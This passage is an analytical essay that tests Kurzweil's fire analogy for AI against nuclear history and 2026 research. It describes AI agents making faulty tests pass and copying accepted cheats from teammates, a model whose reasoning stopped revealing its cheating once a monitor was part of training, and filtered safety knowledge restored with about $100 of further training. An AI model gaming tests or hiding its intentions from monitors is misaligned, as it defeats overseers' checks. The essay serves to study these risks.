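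At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kurzweil said of his childhood nuclear drills, which involved getting under a desk, "And it worked." The audience laughed because the desks obviously did nothing to prevent a nuclear war. It is harder to say how much treaties, deterrence and good sense did to prevent one, because the only record for them, as for the desks, is that no nuclear war followed.

Eighty-one years without nuclear war is also a short record for judging a rare event. If the true risk was 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through those years without a nuclear war was about 44 per cent. If the risk was 0.1 per cent, the chance was about 92 per cent. The peaceful record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk. Yet the chance of avoiding nuclear war for another century is about 90 per cent at the lower risk and about 37 per cent at the higher one, as in the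 village example.

When Kurzweil cited the decline in violence at Asilomar in 2017, Jeffrey Sachs, an economist at Columbia University, raised the related objection that one war could reverse it. Kurzweil's evidence, which he takes from Pinker, is about how likely a person is to die by violence, and very large wars greatly raise that likelihood. In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analyzed records of wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change. Pinker may still be right about why people have become less violent. Murder rates, which reflect many separate events, are much better evidence for him than the absence of a third world war.

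### Only survivors can look back

Past survival is also biased evidence, because only survivors can examine it. People could count the houses London lost because most Londoners survived the fire, but an event that killed everyone would leave nobody to count the losses.

Philosophers disagree about how much this should weaken the evidence. Some think we can learn almost nothing from our survival about risks that would have left no observers. Others think survival is still evidence that the risks were low, since a careful civilisation is more likely to be around to ask the question. The problem is less severe for nuclear war than for extinction, because many nuclear wars would leave survivors who could describe them. On any of these views, near misses such as Petrov's are useful evidence, because we can learn about the danger from them without a disaster happening.

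Kurzweil nearly raised this problem in his 2000 reply to Joy. He imagined telling people from two centuries earlier about the world's nuclear arsenals, which he thought could destroy all mammalian life, and he accepted that they would "think it mad to take such risks". He answered by asking who in 2000 would want to go back. But people in 2000 already knew that the arsenals had not yet destroyed them, which people in 1800 could not have known when judging the risk.

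## How far AI behaves like fire

Kurzweil mostly assumed that AI resembles fire, and he could hardly have tested the assumption when he wrote his TIME essay in 2014. Researchers have since run experiments that bear directly on it, many of them in 2026.

### The same skill for repair and attack

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. In 2024 researchers found several bugs in it that looked worrying, but nobody fixed them because nobody could turn them into an attack (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). Two years later the security firm Calif used AI to build attacks that worked. Calif found the first of two critical flaws in August 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, during an audit that OpenAI was paying for (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). A team at the Google-owned security firm Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later. The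 flaws would let a stranger run code on almost any server that used PHP.

This is the best recent evidence that AI's promise and peril are inseparable. Calif had to do the same work as an attacker to show that the bugs were dangerous, and the websites stayed exposed until someone did that work. The firm said it had used only generally available models, without special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. A criminal who knew as much about PHP could have used the same models.

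The repair came just in time. Details leaked before the planned announcement, Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*. In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before PHP's maintainers released the fixes. British and European cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. Attempts became widespread soon after the fixes came out, perhaps partly because a fix shows attackers where to look. But the title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* indicates that the feared wave of break-ins did not follow. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

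Most flaws that AI finds get much less attention. In November 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted the flaws in a public ledger kept by the AI company Anthropic. The ledger listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, so about 4 per cent had been fixed. VulnCheck also found that attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of all recorded flaws. That share has barely changed, but the number of recorded flaws more than doubled in a year, so the number exploited has roughly doubled too.

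*Patch the Planet* describes OpenAI's programme to reduce maintainers' workload. Security engineers check each finding before it reaches a maintainer and help write the repair. AI may eventually write reliable repairs as fast as it finds flaws, which would shrink the backlog.

A fire warms and burns with the same heat at the same moment. The same skill at finding software flaws can serve attackers and defenders, but the danger grows as soon as someone works out how to exploit a flaw, while the benefit arrives only after someone has written a fix and each server's owner has installed it. Many servers still run outdated versions of PHP, for example. Whether the skill does more good than harm depends heavily on how quickly people write and install fixes.

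### Taking the danger out

Some AI has very little of this problem. Gommers and colleagues reported a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI to read mammograms detected 80.5 per cent of breast cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8 per cent. False alarms were no more common in the AI group. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in that group, though that difference could be due to chance.

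A program that reads mammograms can miss a tumour, but nobody can use it to break into a server or design a virus. Its main danger is a mistake in the job it was built for, which a trial can measure. Kurzweil could answer that the program depends on general progress in image recognition, which also helps weapons find their targets. That is a good reason not to abandon image recognition, but it doesn't make the screening program more dangerous.

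General-purpose models are harder to make safe because they learn from vast collections of text that include dangerous subjects. Developers can try to remove those subjects before training, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). They trained some on the full collection of documents and others on a filtered version, which left out the roughly 8 per cent of documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. They then tested the models on facts that are harmless in themselves but stand in for dangerous knowledge.

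In the harder of two tests, the filtered models did no better than chance. On general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by further training the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after their initial training.

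Filtering failed when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer, because a filtered model could use the passage as well as an ordinary model could. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal handling of such material helped, but no defence they tested withstood further training and a supplied passage together.

Later studies found that the separation can be sharper, at least in small models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens from the training data, where O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents. Their filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered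 model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation.

Filtering gave less encouraging results in the specialised models that biologists use. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters trained with and without viral proteins. In the largest model, filtering worsened predictions about mutations in viral proteins without affecting predictions about other proteins. But most of the loss was in the family of viruses that includes HIV, and there was almost none in the family that includes influenza. Further training on viral proteins restored the lost ability for at most about $80 of computing. By the paper's estimate, undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, provided the attacker had suitable data and knew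 how to use it.

Engineers can therefore take much of a dangerous subject out of a model and keep the rest, which nobody can do with a flame. This counts against any claim that AI's benefits and dangers always come together, and it is close to Kurzweil's own fine-grained relinquishment. But filtering can also remove useful knowledge, since someone designing a vaccine may need the same predictions about viral mutations as someone designing a weapon. And if anyone can download the model, the dangerous knowledge stays out only until somebody spends the hundred dollars to put it back.

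According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering also seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. The PHP flaws suggest a reason, since it is hard to think of any text that developers could remove to leave a model good at programming but unable to spot a programmer's mistake.

### Cheating that spreads

Fire spreads without aiming at anything, and it doesn't respond to its keeper's plans. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating, which also spreads, in AI agents, programs that use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were told not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty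 test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of which ran on one OpenAI model. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code. Of those who saw a cheat that the record listed as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record still cheated.

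In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Where honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated reached only 12 per cent.

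This closely resembles fire spreading from roof to roof, with the warnings as a firebreak, except that approval strongly affected whether these agents cheated. When Vaid added one line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Even with an empty record, and so no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that had not read this. Timing also mattered. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 per cent copied one that the record had already accepted.

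Cheating did not spread to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this, which would support Kurzweil because it would mean developers can build in some resistance. But Vaid also cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which training made matters worse. They used a monitor that could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning, then made the monitor's verdict part of the training. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating but its reasoning stopped revealing the intention, whereas fire does not learn to evade the safeguards used against it.

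These agents were trying to pass a test that people had set, and none had an independent aim of the kind that worried Hawking. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, but all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Still, unlike people tending a fire, the people in charge of these systems have to plan for something that works towards a target and can find a way round a rule to reach it.

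### Kurzweil's reply that AI is part of us

Kurzweil would object to treating AI as a separate actor. In his March 2025 talk, which *Ray Kurzweil* transcribes, he said AI "is coming from within human beings", not from somewhere else, like Mars. He expects people to connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s and then be unable to tell whether a thought came from their biological brain or the AI attached to it. In the 2024 TIME extract, he argues that AI will reflect human values because in an important sense it will be us.

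If Kurzweil is right that people will merge with AI, fire is a poor comparison for a different reason, because people keep their distance from fire. He could improve the comparison with Wrangham's point that people cannot live on raw food, since their dependence on cooking means they have in a way merged with fire. But as Joy pointed out, depending on a technology is different from controlling it.

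Timing is a bigger difficulty. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the merger for the 2030s, so even on his forecast AI may match people for several years while still being separate from them. He came close to admitting this in an October 2024 interview in the same collection, when he said of today's language models, "It seems like it's somebody else."

AI's human origin also doesn't guarantee that it will behave well. Vaid suggests that the agents copied their group's cheating partly because models learn from human writing, and people tend to break a rule when they see others break it and get away with it. Kurzweil doesn't rely only on humans merging with AI. In the TIME extract, he says people should stop placing their hopes in the distinction between humans and AI and work on making the systems safe.

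### Knowing what it will do

People managed fire long before eighteenth-century chemists worked out what burning is. They knew that it needs fuel and air, that it climbs, and that water puts most fires out. That was enough, because fire behaves much the same from one day to the next. To control something, people need to be able to predict its behaviour, but they don't always need to understand it deeply.

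Kurzweil illustrated his 2024 admission about superintelligent AI with a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. He wrote that even if the program explained its strategy, the best human player would not fully understand the explanation without some brain enhancement.

Today's models already surprise the people who study them. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to suppress the dangerous knowledge further, but the models' test scores often went up. Vaid's results are more worrying for anyone who has to approve a system for use. A company that tested the main model on its own would have found that it rarely cheated, and would have badly underestimated how often it cheated in a team.

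It is also hard to find out why a model did something. Vaid's agents often wrote that they cheated because the record showed a cheat being accepted, but a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes. Vaid therefore examined the internals of a small open model for signs that it was treating the record as permission. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission to cheat, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The difference is in the expected direction, but the margins of error overlap.

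People can sometimes check an answer without understanding where it came from. GPT-5.6 Sol helped Calif find a flaw in PHP, and people can see that the attack works without knowing how the model helped. But relying on a check is only as safe as the check itself, and Vaid's agents cheated by exploiting a faulty one. If people cannot follow a decision, they will also find it hard to design a sound test of it.

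### Who holds it

In 2014 Kurzweil took comfort in AI being in "1 billion or 2 billion hands". More than a billion people now use AI far more capable than anything on a phone in 2014, so he was right that it would be widely shared. In his March 2025 talk he went further, saying that anyone could use the smartest systems, which only governments once had, for a small subscription.

That claim was too strong by the end of 2026. The public can buy very good AI, but the laboratories have better models that they have not released. In October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of its new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

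People who subscribe to an AI model also depend on the company that runs it, which can monitor them, block them or withdraw the model. Someone who lights a torch at a neighbour's hearth doesn't need the neighbour afterwards. Models that people can download are much more like fire in this respect, because anyone can copy and alter them and nobody can recall the copies. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. The research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

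OpenAI urges people to use the "defenders' window", the time in which defenders can apply AI to old weaknesses before attackers exploit them. In PHP's case, the fixes came about two months after Calif's first discovery. A gap of six or seven months is long enough for fixes like these, but probably too short to fix thousands of flaws in less well-known software. It also doesn't protect against attackers who can misuse the closed models directly.

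In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that the powers of AI should be "broadly distributed", so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. Wide distribution would help more defenders, but it would also give the models to people who will spend a hundred dollars to remove a safeguard. Withholding the strongest models keeps them from those people for a while but leaves a handful of companies in control, which is close to the concentration of control that Kurzweil dismissed as a film plot in 2014.
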